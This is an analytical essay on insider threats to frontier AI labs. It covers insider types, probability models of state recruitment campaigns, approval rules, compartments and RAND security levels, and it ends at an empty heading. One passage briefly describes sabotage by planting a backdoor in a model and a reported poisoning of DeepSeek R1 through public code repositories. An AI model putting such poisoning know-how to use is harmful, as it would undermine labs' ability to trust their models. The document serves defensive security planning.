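# Insider threats to frontier AI labs: lone actors and state-coordinated recruitment

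## What an insider could take, and the models of who that insider is

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at the limit of what current technology can do. Its staff need access to its most valuable property to do their jobs. An insider is a person with authorised access to a lab's systems, premises or knowledge who uses it to harm the lab. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security, uses a broader definition, a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and includes people who do so unwittingly. The narrower definition excludes an engineer who talks too freely at a conference, though an adversary may learn just as much from her as from a deliberate insider.

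A security team planning for insider threats has to decide whether it is guarding against a few employees who go wrong separately, each for private reasons, or against an organisation, typically a state's intelligence service, that selects employees and steers them. Each of these is a threat model, meaning a stated set of assumptions about who may attack, what they want, what they can do and how they would do it. If employees go wrong separately, requiring two people to approve any copying of a sensitive file protects it well, because the second person is very probably honest. If somebody outside is recruiting inside the lab, the second person may be a recruit too, and an investigation that closes after finding one culprit may miss others.

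### Weights and insights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the lead author of a study of weight theft by RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo argued that weights are a target largely because training a model costs far more than running it. Estimates in 2024 put the training of GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, and training costs were rising fast. Running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief avoids the cost of training and also escapes the developer's supervision, since nobody monitors his queries and he can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

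Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to build or train models better, and they are held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, sorts them by the stage at which they help. Some improve training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its behaviour. Still others make finished models cheaper to run or better at their tasks. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

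Model weights and insights can leak in different ways. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. That is too much to memorise or dictate, so an insider has to copy it across a network or onto a drive. A lab can therefore keep its weights on servers, bar them from laptops and monitor the ways they could be copied out. An insight may leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It can also leak from more places, because the engineers who apply a technique have to know it, and they write about it in notebooks, chat messages and slides. Some insights are large, such as a complete training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind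 most current language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Employees also keep insights after their access ends, and they may not recognise which ones the lab regards as secret. The RAND study treats former employees as a separate route of attack for this reason. Its example, however, is the US indictment of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, which concerns files he allegedly uploaded before he left to start a company.

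Stolen weights are one working model, which newer models will overtake, whereas a stolen insight may improve every model that its new owner trains afterwards. Someone who had obtained the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but would have known how to make any language model much more usable. But training takes computing power, data and skilled staff. An individual can run or publish stolen weights with modest means, but usually needs a rich partner, which may be a competitor or a state, to profit from a training method. The kind of asset stolen therefore has some bearing on who is likely to be behind the theft.

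Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty specialists, who ranked human intelligence, meaning attacks that work through people, as the most serious category of threat to insights. The specialists also thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees. These are informed judgements about what is feasible, not measurements of how often such attacks happen.

As well as stealing from a lab, an insider can sabotage a model by changing its training data, code or weights, for instance to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The lab can then no longer rely on the model. According to IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and from outside the company, did something similar to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories that its developer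 used for training. An employee with access to the training data could alter it directly.

Eavesdropping matters more for insights than for weights, because a hidden microphone may capture a whole insight but can at best help someone stealing weights get a password. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that US prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and that he denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia.

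### Four types of insider

Martin and Mercer describe insiders by several characteristics, two of which are the most useful for separating lone actors from agents of a state. The first is external influence, which ranges from self-directed insiders to those whom an outside party manipulates, directs or coerces. The second is whether the person intended harm before joining or formed that intent afterwards. Their scale of influence leaves little room for someone whom nobody directs but whom a state is ready to reward, a middle case that also needs a name.

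A lone insider acts alone, without direction or reward from a state. A state-incentivised insider acts on her own initiative, drawn by money, status or funding that a state offers for foreign technology. A state-directed insider has been recruited, willingly or under pressure, by a state's officers or agents and takes instructions from them. A placed insider takes a job at the lab to gain access for a state or other outside body she already works for.

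| Type | Who starts it | Who chooses the target | Who pays | Accomplices | Likely traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone | The employee | The employee, from what she can reach | Nobody, or a buyer she finds herself | Unlikely | Mostly on the lab's own systems: odd downloads, private uploads |
| State-incentivised | The employee, in answer to an offer | The employee, guided by what the state funds | The state, often after the theft | Possible: business partners, sponsors | Funding applications, business plans and company records, besides downloads |
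| State-directed | An officer or go-between | Usually the officer | The state, unless it relies on threats or shared beliefs | Likely: a handler, sometimes other recruits | Contacts, payments, travel; few on the lab's systems if she only talks |
| Placed | The outside body, before she applies | The outside body | The outside body, on top of the lab's salary | Likely: trainers, a handler | In her past: work history, references, earlier contacts |

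The entries on accomplices and traces are expectations based on how each type works, and real cases will fit them less neatly. An invented engineer, Hollis, illustrates the differences. She has spent three years on the training code of a lab's largest model, and in every version of her story the lab's method for cleaning training data ends up outside the lab.

In the lone version, her manager gives the promotion she wanted to someone else. She decides to found a company, and over two weekends she copies the data-cleaning code to a private account. She picks that code because she wrote half of it and knows what it is worth. Nobody has asked her for it, so she has no paymaster or handler whose messages might expose her, and the lab's best chance of catching her is its own logs. A lone actor may also have a motive other than money. When a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024,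 Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a client, who had put the weights online anonymously. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Mistral had guarded the model rather loosely.

Suppose instead that Hollis bears no grudge and comes across a talent programme, a government scheme that offers pay, research money or start-up funding to attract experts from abroad. People can apply honestly on the strength of their own skill, but Hollis decides that her application would look stronger with the lab's method in it. No official has told her to steal, and the people who read her application may never learn that she did. But the state influenced what she took by announcing which fields it would fund, and it pays her once she has something to show. On the lab's systems, this looks just like the lone version. The application and the business plan set it apart, and an investigator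 with a warrant might find them, but a lab's security team probably would not.

In the state-directed version, a stranger invites Hollis to give a paid talk. Afterwards he asks for her slides, then for a small favour that breaks a minor rule, and later for the data-cleaning method. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that each step in this gradual approach looks harmless, and that if the employee balks, the recruiter can threaten to report the steps she has already taken. Recruiters also fit their story to what a person already believes. Hollis might think that she is helping a journalist inform the public, or helping to keep AI open to everyone. She would then be working for a state without knowing it, and would sincerely tell investigators that she had acted on her own conscience. She would still count as a state-directed insider, because the type depends on who is steering her.

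The officer behind her has reason to recruit a second employee, who may have access to files that the first does not. In a complaint announced by the U.S. Department of Justice, prosecutors alleged that Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, to use their company credentials on the kingdom's behalf between November 2014 and May 2015. Abouammo was convicted at trial and sentenced to 42 months in prison, according to the department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. The target was information about Twitter users, which is very different from model weights.

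In the placed version, Hollis was working for an intelligence service before she sent the lab her CV. The service paid for her training, chose the lab and told her which team to ask for. Monitoring for changes in behaviour may find little, because she was never loyal to the lab. Nevo's historical example is Kim Philby, whom Soviet intelligence recruited as a Cambridge student and then directed towards the most sensitive parts of the British state. The method takes years and a great deal of money. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common, while Nevo said he had no real sense of how common placement is.

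Martin and Mercer also judge that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside power recruits and directs them. This is plausible, since such an insider combines her access with the resources of an organisation that RAND grades well above any single employee as an attacker. But the judgement rests more on professional experience than on data, and Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk flimsy.

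### Acting alone and being independent

Security planning often treats a workforce as many independent individuals, as Nevo's best-known calculation does. Suppose a lab gives fifty people full access to its weights and is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. The chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one leak is close to two-thirds. This multiplication is valid only if the fifty events are independent, meaning that learning that one employee had leaked the weights would not change the odds for the other forty-nine.

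Thefts by insiders may not be independent events, even when every offender acts alone. Two engineers who have never met might read the same call for funding applications and each copy some code, with no accomplices or orders. Because the same offer prompted both thefts, a lab that discovers the first has reason to think the second more likely. The shared cause need not involve a state. A cancelled bonus can anger a whole team, and a gap in the download logs can tempt everyone who notices it. A first theft can also make a second less likely if it leads the lab to tighten its controls. State-directed thefts can themselves be unrelated, because two rival intelligence services may each recruit an employee without knowing about the other.

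Records of past offenders do not settle whether insiders act alone. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations underestimate insider activity because capable insiders hide it. If they are right, known cases probably overrepresent people who left traces on company systems, and an employee who copies files in bulk leaves far more traces than one who describes a training method over dinner. The records will also omit any handler whom nobody identified. A lab that finds only solitary offenders in its records would still need to ask what they had in common before they acted, such as a message from the same recruiter or an application to the same fund.

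## How coordination changes the probabilities

If one recruiter approaches several employees, their decisions depend on a common event, and the multiplication behind Nevo's two-in-three figure no longer holds. In its general form, that calculation has two inputs: the number of employees with access, n, and the chance that any one of them turns against the lab in a given year, p. Each employee stays honest with probability 1 − p. If the employees are independent, all of them stay honest with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one insider is

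1 − (1 − p)^n

A recruitment campaign needs three inputs. A state acts against the lab in a given year with probability q. If it acts, it approaches k employees, and each accepts with probability a. The chance of at least one insider is then

q × [1 − (1 − a)^k]

In a hypothetical lab, 200 employees have access. In the independent model, each employee becomes an insider threat with a yearly probability of 0.001. In the campaign model, the state acts with a yearly probability of 0.2 and approaches 20 employees, each of whom accepts with probability 0.05. These invented figures give both models the same average of 0.2 insiders a year (200 × 0.001 and 0.2 × 20 × 0.05), so any difference in the results comes from coordination alone.

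In the independent model, the chance of at least one insider is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. In the campaign model, the chance that a campaign finds at least one recruit is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The chance that there is a campaign is 0.2, so the overall chance of at least one recruit is about 13%.

Coordination makes it less likely that the lab has any insider in a given year, because it concentrates the same average number of insiders in fewer years. Four years in five have no campaign and no insiders. In the remaining year, the lab probably has at least one and may well have several. Once an investigator has caught one insider, the chance that a second is still at work is about 10% in the independent model and 41% in the campaign model.

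### When a theft needs two people

Suppose the lab requires two-person approval to copy its weights, and honest approvers always refuse an insider's request. Experiments on approval rules give some evidence of how often real approvers refuse. A theft now needs at least two insiders. The probability of having at least two is one minus the probability of having none and the probability of having exactly one.

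In the independent model, the chance of exactly one insider is 200 × 0.001 × 0.999^199, or 0.164. Subtracting this and the 0.819 chance of no insider from 1 leaves a 1.7% chance of two or more. The chance of two insiders working together is at most that, since they are strangers with separate motives and would have to find each other without asking the wrong colleague. In the campaign model, the chance of exactly one recruit, given a campaign, is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19, or 0.377, and the chance of two or more is 0.264. Multiplying 0.264 by the 0.2 chance of a campaign gives 5.3%. These recruits don't need to find each other, because their handler knows them all.

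These figures assume that an insider can choose who approves her request. If the lab's software instead picks the approver at random from the other 199 people, an insider with one accomplice has a 1 in 199 chance of being matched with him. If each insider makes one request, the average number of requests that go from one insider to another in the independent model is 200 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0002. In the campaign model, the 20 people approached form 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of requester and approver. The probability that both members of a pair have accepted is 0.05 × 0.05, and the probability that the software matches them is 1/199. Multiplying 380 by these probabilities and by 0.2 gives an average of 0.00095. Averages this small are almost the same as probabilities, so the yearly risk is about 0.02% in the independent model and 0.1% in the campaign model.

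Coordination multiplies the risk by three to five under either approval rule. Changing the rule has a larger effect, since the random draw divides the campaign risk by more than fifty. The handler contributes to the theft mainly by bringing two recruits together, which the random draw makes useless. The draw also reduces the risk more than requiring a third signature would. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-man rule. If the invented lab required three people but let the insider choose them, the campaign risk would fall only to 1.5%.

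The random draw also has weaknesses. If each insider can make ten requests without raising suspicion, the two risks rise to roughly 0.2% and 0.8%. If only five engineers understand a request well enough to judge it, an accomplice among them has a one in four chance of receiving it. No approval rule protects insights that an employee carries in her head, so the figures of 18% and 13% still apply to those.

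Giving more employees access can also either raise or lower the risk. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to nuclear facilities can make them less secure, partly because each new guard might be working with the attackers. Bunn replied that a larger force also has enough people for a two-man rule, and that one traitor among twenty guards does less damage than one among five. In the invented lab, raising the number of people with access from 200 to 400 increases the independent risk of at least one insider from 18% to 33%. But if the state still approaches only 20 people, the larger pool of approvers halves the campaign risk under a random draw.

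The 33% figure holds only if p stays the same as the lab grows, which may not be the case. Vetting often becomes less reliable when more people need security clearances (Stanford News, 2017), which about 5.1 million Americans held in 2014. A lab that hires quickly may also vet less reliably.

### Common causes in reliability engineering

A plant may fit two pressure sensors so that one still works if the other breaks, but a blockage in a pipe that feeds both will disable both. Engineers call the failure of several components from a shared cause a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain how engineers calculate the risk of one.

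The most widely used method is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. Beta is thus the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. For two components of which either is sufficient, tested at intervals of length τ, the average probability that neither works when needed is approximately

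[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The first term is small because it multiplies one small number by another, as in the approval rule with independent insiders, but the second term does not. If λτ is 0.01 and β is 0.05, the first term is 0.00003 and the second is 0.00025. Shared causes account for only one failure in twenty, yet they contribute about eight times as much to the risk as independent failures. A checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives β values of 1% to 10% for sensors.

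The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component, which would correspond to a recruiter whom nobody refuses. The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, is closer to a recruitment campaign. It assumes that shocks arrive at random and that each shock makes each component fail with some fixed probability. A campaign corresponds to a shock, and the acceptance rate corresponds to the probability that a component fails. Rausand and Lundteigen work through an example with three components, any one of which can keep the system working. Independent failures contribute 0.000021 to the probability that the system fails when needed, and shocks contribute 0.00035, almost seventeen times as much.

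Rausand and Lundteigen also distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, a property that exposes several components to the same cause. For insiders, the root cause might be a state's decision to recruit. Coupling factors might include working in the same team, attending the same conference or sharing a grievance against a manager. Engineers weaken coupling by separating components and making them different. A lab could do something similar by drawing approvers from a different team, because the same recruiter or cancelled bonus is less likely to have affected people in both teams.

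Engineers have data that security teams lack. Operators of American nuclear plants report equipment failures, and Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draw on those reports. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 164 common-cause events between 1997 and 2001 and 13 between 2017 and 2020. Engineers can use such counts to calculate how often a failure involves two components, three components and so on. The estimates are still uncertain. They vary greatly between types of component, and Ma and colleagues expect them to become harder to make as failures become rarer.

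Even with good reporting, the shock rate is difficult to measure. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that estimating it requires a record of every shock, including those that broke nothing. A lab would likewise need a record of every campaign, including those in which all the employees refused and none mentioned it.

### The cost of being refused

Anyone a recruiter approaches could report him, a risk that a lone insider avoids by asking nobody for help. If the state in the invented example approaches 20 people and one accepts, any of the 19 who refused may tell the lab. If each of them reports the approach with probability 5%, the chance that nobody does is 0.95^19, or 38%. If each reports it with probability 30%, the chance is 0.7^19, or about 0.1%.

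A recruiter can reduce this exposure by approaching people one at a time and stopping as soon as somebody accepts. Suppose a single report ends the campaign before anything leaves the lab. With up to 20 approaches, the recruiter has a 45% chance of gaining one recruit if 5% of those who refuse report the approach, and a 15% chance if 30% do. The chance was 64% with no reporting.

Reporting hinders a campaign more when it needs two recruits. Under two-person approval where the insider chooses the approver, the yearly campaign risk falls from 5.3% to 3.1% at the lower reporting rate and to 0.4% at the higher one. The 0.4% risk is below the 1.7% upper limit for independent insiders. Whether coordination makes a two-person theft more likely can therefore depend on how often people who refuse recruitment report it.

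Employees can only report a recruitment attempt if they recognise it. Someone who declines a friendly stranger's invitation to give a paid talk may see nothing to report, so the reporting rate could be low even among loyal staff. The gradual recruitment that Nevo described would keep it low. Several reports about the same stranger would be much more useful to a security team than one, but only if someone sees them together.

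### An attacker who chooses

The campaign model has so far treated all employees as equally likely to accept. Suppose instead that 20 of the 200 each have a 20% chance of accepting and the other 180 each have a chance of about 3.3%, so the average is still 5%. A recruiter who approaches 20 people at random has about the same chance of a recruit as before. One who can identify the 20 susceptible employees has a 67% chance after only five approaches. If four of the five refuse and each reports with probability 30%, the chance that nobody reports is 24%, compared with 0.1% for the 20 random approaches.

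Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does, can help analyse such choices. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* introduces a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker goes after whoever has the least protection, and lists insider threats as one application. The average trustworthiness of a lab's staff is therefore a poor guide to the lab's exposure.

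Many game models of insiders cannot represent a recruiter or several recruits. *Adaptive Mitigation of Insider Threats via Off-Policy Learning* (2026) has two players, a decision-maker and one potential insider who seems to share the decision-maker's goal but secretly pursues another. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) criticises an earlier two-player game for assuming that each side fully knows the other's beliefs and preferences, which is seldom true in practice.

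*Managing the Weakest Link* (Laszka, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) includes an outside recruiter. In its game, a manager, Alice, must share a secret with a certain number of her employees, and a spy, Eve, offers a bribe to one employee. Each employee has a price below which she will not talk. Alice and Eve know the range of possible prices but not the exact price, and Eve does not know whom Alice has told.

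Eve will not bribe an employee if the bribe costs more than the secret's value multiplied by the chance that the employee knows it. Laszka and colleagues show that, when every price within an employee's range is equally likely, Alice can make all bribes unprofitable if the number of people she must tell is less than the sum of the employees' highest possible prices divided by the secret's value. For a frontier lab, this limit could be very low. If 200 employees each had a highest possible price of $1 million and the secret was worth $100 million to the buyer (both dollar figures are invented), the limit would be two people.

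Above the limit, Eve offers her target enough to be certain of success, and the secret leaks if that person knows it. Alice's only defence is then to choose her team partly at random. She should give every employee some chance of selection, including the less trustworthy ones, because if she chose only the most trusted people, Eve would know exactly whom to bribe.

A lab could hardly assign researchers to teams by lottery, and its published papers often reveal who works on what. Choosing approvers at random applies the same principle and is much easier. The game also limits Eve to one target, and Laszka and colleagues leave for later work how she should weigh additional targets against the risk of discovery. The reporting figures above roughly illustrate that trade-off.

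An attacker may also learn things the defender doesn't know. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example with two possible attacks, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. A defender who treats these as fixed odds expects B and puts all his resources into defending against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, he will choose B 60% of the time and A the other 40%. Defending only against B would then save an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the defence between the two would save 576,000.

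Brown and Cox add that a risk ranking can become inaccurate if the attacker learns of it and avoids the options at the top. If a lab watches its researchers closely and its data-centre contractors loosely, a state may approach the contractors, even if their measured risk was low when the lab set its priorities. Only an attacker who chooses targets deliberately adapts in this way, and a lone insider does not usually compare the lab's departments before acting.

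*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) finds that the best way to divide a defensive budget depends on whether the risk comes from chance or from a strategic opponent. Against chance events, it is best to concentrate spending on priority sites. A lab cannot know in advance which kind of risk it faces. *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models a government that is similarly unsure whether its opponent chooses targets strategically.

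### Inputs nobody has measured

A lab can count only one of the quantities in the worked example, n, the number of people with access. Nobody has published reliable values for the others at frontier AI labs: how often an employee turns unprompted, how often a state starts a campaign, how many people it approaches, how many accept and how many of the rest report it. Past cases can be used to calculate what shares of caught insiders were recruited and self-started, but not any of these values. Sagan said at a Stanford event that his exchange with Bunn had made both of them realise that they lacked good empirical work on insider threats (CISAC, 2017). Bunn had made a similar complaint about the figures in Sagan's article. Sagan assumed that each extra guard subtracts 15% from the effectiveness of every guard, so that a force of six is worthless. Bunn showed that effectiveness doesn't fall to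 zero if it is multiplied by 0.85 instead, and no public data could show which assumption was better.

The invented example is just as sensitive. The table varies only p and a, and it leaves out reporting by people who refuse. The second column of figures gives upper limits for independent insiders, because they would still have to find each other.

| Model | One insider is enough | Insider chooses the approver | Lab draws the approver at random |
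|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, p = 0.0001 | 2.0% | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| Independent, p = 0.001 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| Independent, p = 0.005 | 63% | 26% | 0.5% |
| Campaign, a = 0.01 | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| Campaign, a = 0.05 | 13% | 5.3% | 0.1% |
| Campaign, a = 0.10 | 18% | 12% | 0.4% |

When one insider is enough for a theft, the risk from a campaign cannot exceed 20%, the chance that the state acts at all. In the original example, independent insiders pose the greater risk, but the campaign does if p falls below about 0.0007. When a theft needs two people and the insider chooses the approver, the campaign poses the greater risk in the original example. That order reverses if the acceptance rate falls below about 2.5%, and it may reverse if p rises above about 0.0018. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty about either quantity, so a lab cannot use the arithmetic to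 determine which model describes its situation. Drawing the approver at random has a much more consistent effect, reducing the risk of a two-person theft by a factor of at least thirty in every row of the table.

A lab may face both threats in the same year. If a campaign and private motives operate independently, the chance of at least one insider, using the values of the original example, is 1 − 0.82 × 0.87, or about 29%. An offer that tempts employees to act on their own initiative fits neither formula exactly. Like a campaign, it is one event that affects many people, but there is no recruiter who could introduce them to each other or whom a loyal employee could report.

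## How security frameworks and lab policies describe the insider

Security planners at frontier labs have no measured rates of betrayal or recruitment, so they rely on the judgement of specialists, which several organisations have gathered into frameworks. These frameworks are good evidence of what defenders expect and which protections they consider worthwhile, but weaker evidence of what attackers do, because experts can only describe attacks they have heard of or imagined.

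The later frameworks build on *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and only two specialised in insider threats. RAND used the interviews and published records to compile 38 attack vectors, or techniques that bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. RAND included a vector if it had been used in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several of them knew of unpublicised cases.

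Few of those real-world cases involved AI models. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited the Mistral leak and an earlier one from Meta. But many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the small number of known thefts is only mildly reassuring.

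### Where RAND places the insider

RAND sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers of the matching grade. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same grades in their later study of algorithmic insights.

| Grade | Comparable operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
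| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but sensitive access | Crime syndicates, industrial espionage organisations, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
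| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise |

An ordinary insider therefore shares the third grade with crime syndicates, although the two have little in common. A disgruntled senior researcher has little besides access, which a syndicate with money, staff and hacking tools still has to gain. RAND grouped them because defending against either requires a similar investment, but it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap.

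SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A lab that met the SL2 benchmark would keep its weights on servers, log every sensitive interaction with the weights and monitor copies. These measures might catch a careless employee stealing the weights, but their main purpose is to stop outsiders.

At SL3, the lab gives fewer people access to the weights, and those who keep it must work through software that limits copying. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The lab also runs an insider threat programme and hires an outside team to test its defences against a malicious employee. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors. At SL5, the lab supervises everyone's physical access and actively protects executives and others who handle sensitive material.

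RAND's experts disagreed about how far a lab should reduce access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. In Nevo's calculation, reducing access from 50 people to 20 lowers the chance of a leak from 64% to 33%. The benefit against a recruiter may be much smaller. The hypothetical state in the campaign model approaches only 20 people, so reducing access from 200 people to 20 would not change its chance of finding a recruit.

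RAND's grades describe an attacker's resources, whereas the four types of insider differ in who is influencing the employee, so matching the two takes some inference. Hollis, the hypothetical engineer, belongs in OC3 when she acts alone. She probably stays there when a talent programme tempts her, since she still relies on her own access and skills. When an intelligence officer directs her, or sends her to apply for the job, she becomes part of an OC4 or OC5 operation. A lab at SL3 has planned for the first two cases but not yet for the other two. The download logs may look the same in all four, so the lab may be unable to tell whether its plan covers her.

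### Bribery, extortion and placement

RAND's experts also judged how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each vector. RAND published the results as scores from 1 to 5, each representing a range of probabilities. Five of the vectors work through people or the organisation's leadership.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
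| Extortion | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Candidate placement | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Leverage over the organisation, for example through investment | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Access that the organisation's leaders approve | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% |

These probabilities apply to a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. An operation counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if completing the theft requires other methods. Each score reflects the most capable attacker in the grade. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND looked for a rough centre of opinion instead of calculating an average. Opinions varied widely on some categories, including human intelligence, so the figures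 are better for comparing vectors than for estimating a lab's risk.

RAND's scores also leave out how often attackers try, so nobody can turn them into a yearly risk without estimating how often states begin campaigns. The scores correspond roughly to the chance, in the campaign model, that a campaign finds a recruit once it has begun. The model's invented value for that chance, 64%, happens to fall within RAND's range for bribery by an OC4 state.

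By these estimates, the best crime syndicate is about as likely as a standard state operation to succeed with bribery or extortion. Coordinating insiders therefore does not require a state. A gang hoping to sell a model could pay one employee and threaten another, and together they would defeat an approval rule just as two state recruits would. SL3 should stop such employees, even though they are neither lone insiders nor directed by a state.

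The experts saw a clear difference between gangs and states on placement. RAND assigned the measures against each vector to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. Under that rule, a lab should address bribery and extortion by SL3 but can leave placement until SL4. The distinction is plausible, since an intelligence service that trains agents for years can also wait while they apply for jobs. It can also reuse them, because many organisations look for similar qualities in candidates and an existing agent may need little extra training for a particular lab.

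RAND's examples give less support to the high scores for placement. Two of them, Kim Philby and Marcus Klingberg, spied for the Soviet Union from within state institutions, Klingberg as deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute. The third is a Motorola software engineer accused of sending confidential materials to China, but the accusation does not establish that anyone placed her in the job. The estimate that a top-priority operation would succeed more than 80% of the time depends mainly on what experts believe intelligence services can do.

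### When the asset is in people's heads

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 vectors for algorithmic insights, six of them new. The new ones include former employees, looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, and elicitation, which means drawing information out of people in conversation. The workshop's twenty experts judged, yes or no, whether each vector was feasible for each grade of attacker, and the researchers converted the combined answers into a five-point scale. They then compared the attackers' apparent abilities with the apparent strength of the defences and adjusted the security levels where the two did not match.

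The study treats an insider as acting without authorisation if she passes an insight to someone who should not have it, even if she was entitled to know it herself. By this definition, an engineer who describes a training method to such a person over dinner has attacked the lab, even if she has not misused any of its systems.

The main defence is to reduce how much any one person knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartments, which are groups of people and systems allowed to hold a particular secret. At the second of their five insight security levels (ISLs), the lab informally limits sensitive research to the teams that need it and has structured exit procedures for departing staff. At the third, the lab defines its compartments formally, screens new employees and uses software to look for unusual behaviour, because one knowledgeable employee may be able to carry out a complete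 theft alone.

The fourth level is meant to withstand standard state operations, and it intrudes much further into employees' lives. They must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and work remotely only from approved locations. Mandatory holidays and job rotation help the lab notice irregularities that surface when the usual person is away. Encryption separates the compartments, so even an operative planted by a state should reach only one area of research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that detecting such an operative remains difficult. Their fifth level forbids anyone to belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments and adds a vetting process equivalent to government clearance. They regard this vetting as a more direct but still imperfect defence.

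Compartments also help against a recruiter who runs several insiders, though less than they do against independent insiders. Suppose the invented lab divides a training method among three compartments of about 67 people each, and no part is useful without the others. A state that approaches seven people in each compartment, with the usual acceptance rate of 5%, has a 30% chance of recruiting someone in a given compartment but only a 2.7% chance of recruiting someone in all three. With a 20% chance of a campaign each year, the yearly risk of losing the whole method is about 0.5%. The chance that all three compartments contain independent insiders is about 0.03%, and those insiders would still need to find each other. Coordination makes theft of the whole method roughly twenty times more likely, but the risk is still far below the 13% chance that the state recruits at least one person.

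The calculation holds only if the secret can be divided, and a compact idea may not be divisible. If one compartment holds an insight like the attention mechanism, recruiting one person there is enough to obtain it. Compartments also interfere with research that combines ideas from different areas. The experts at the workshop largely agreed that strong security requires the strictest measures, and on how burdensome those measures would be. They disagreed about whether a particular lab's insights were worth the disruption.

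Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some organisations to choose different security levels for different assets, such as the fourth level for weights and the second for insights. Such a lab would have planned for a state recruiting an employee to steal the weights, but would have treated insiders who leak its methods as largely out of scope. Some of its personnel checks would help with both, but it would be weakest against leaks of its methods, which require the least equipment.

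### A draft standard for the highest level

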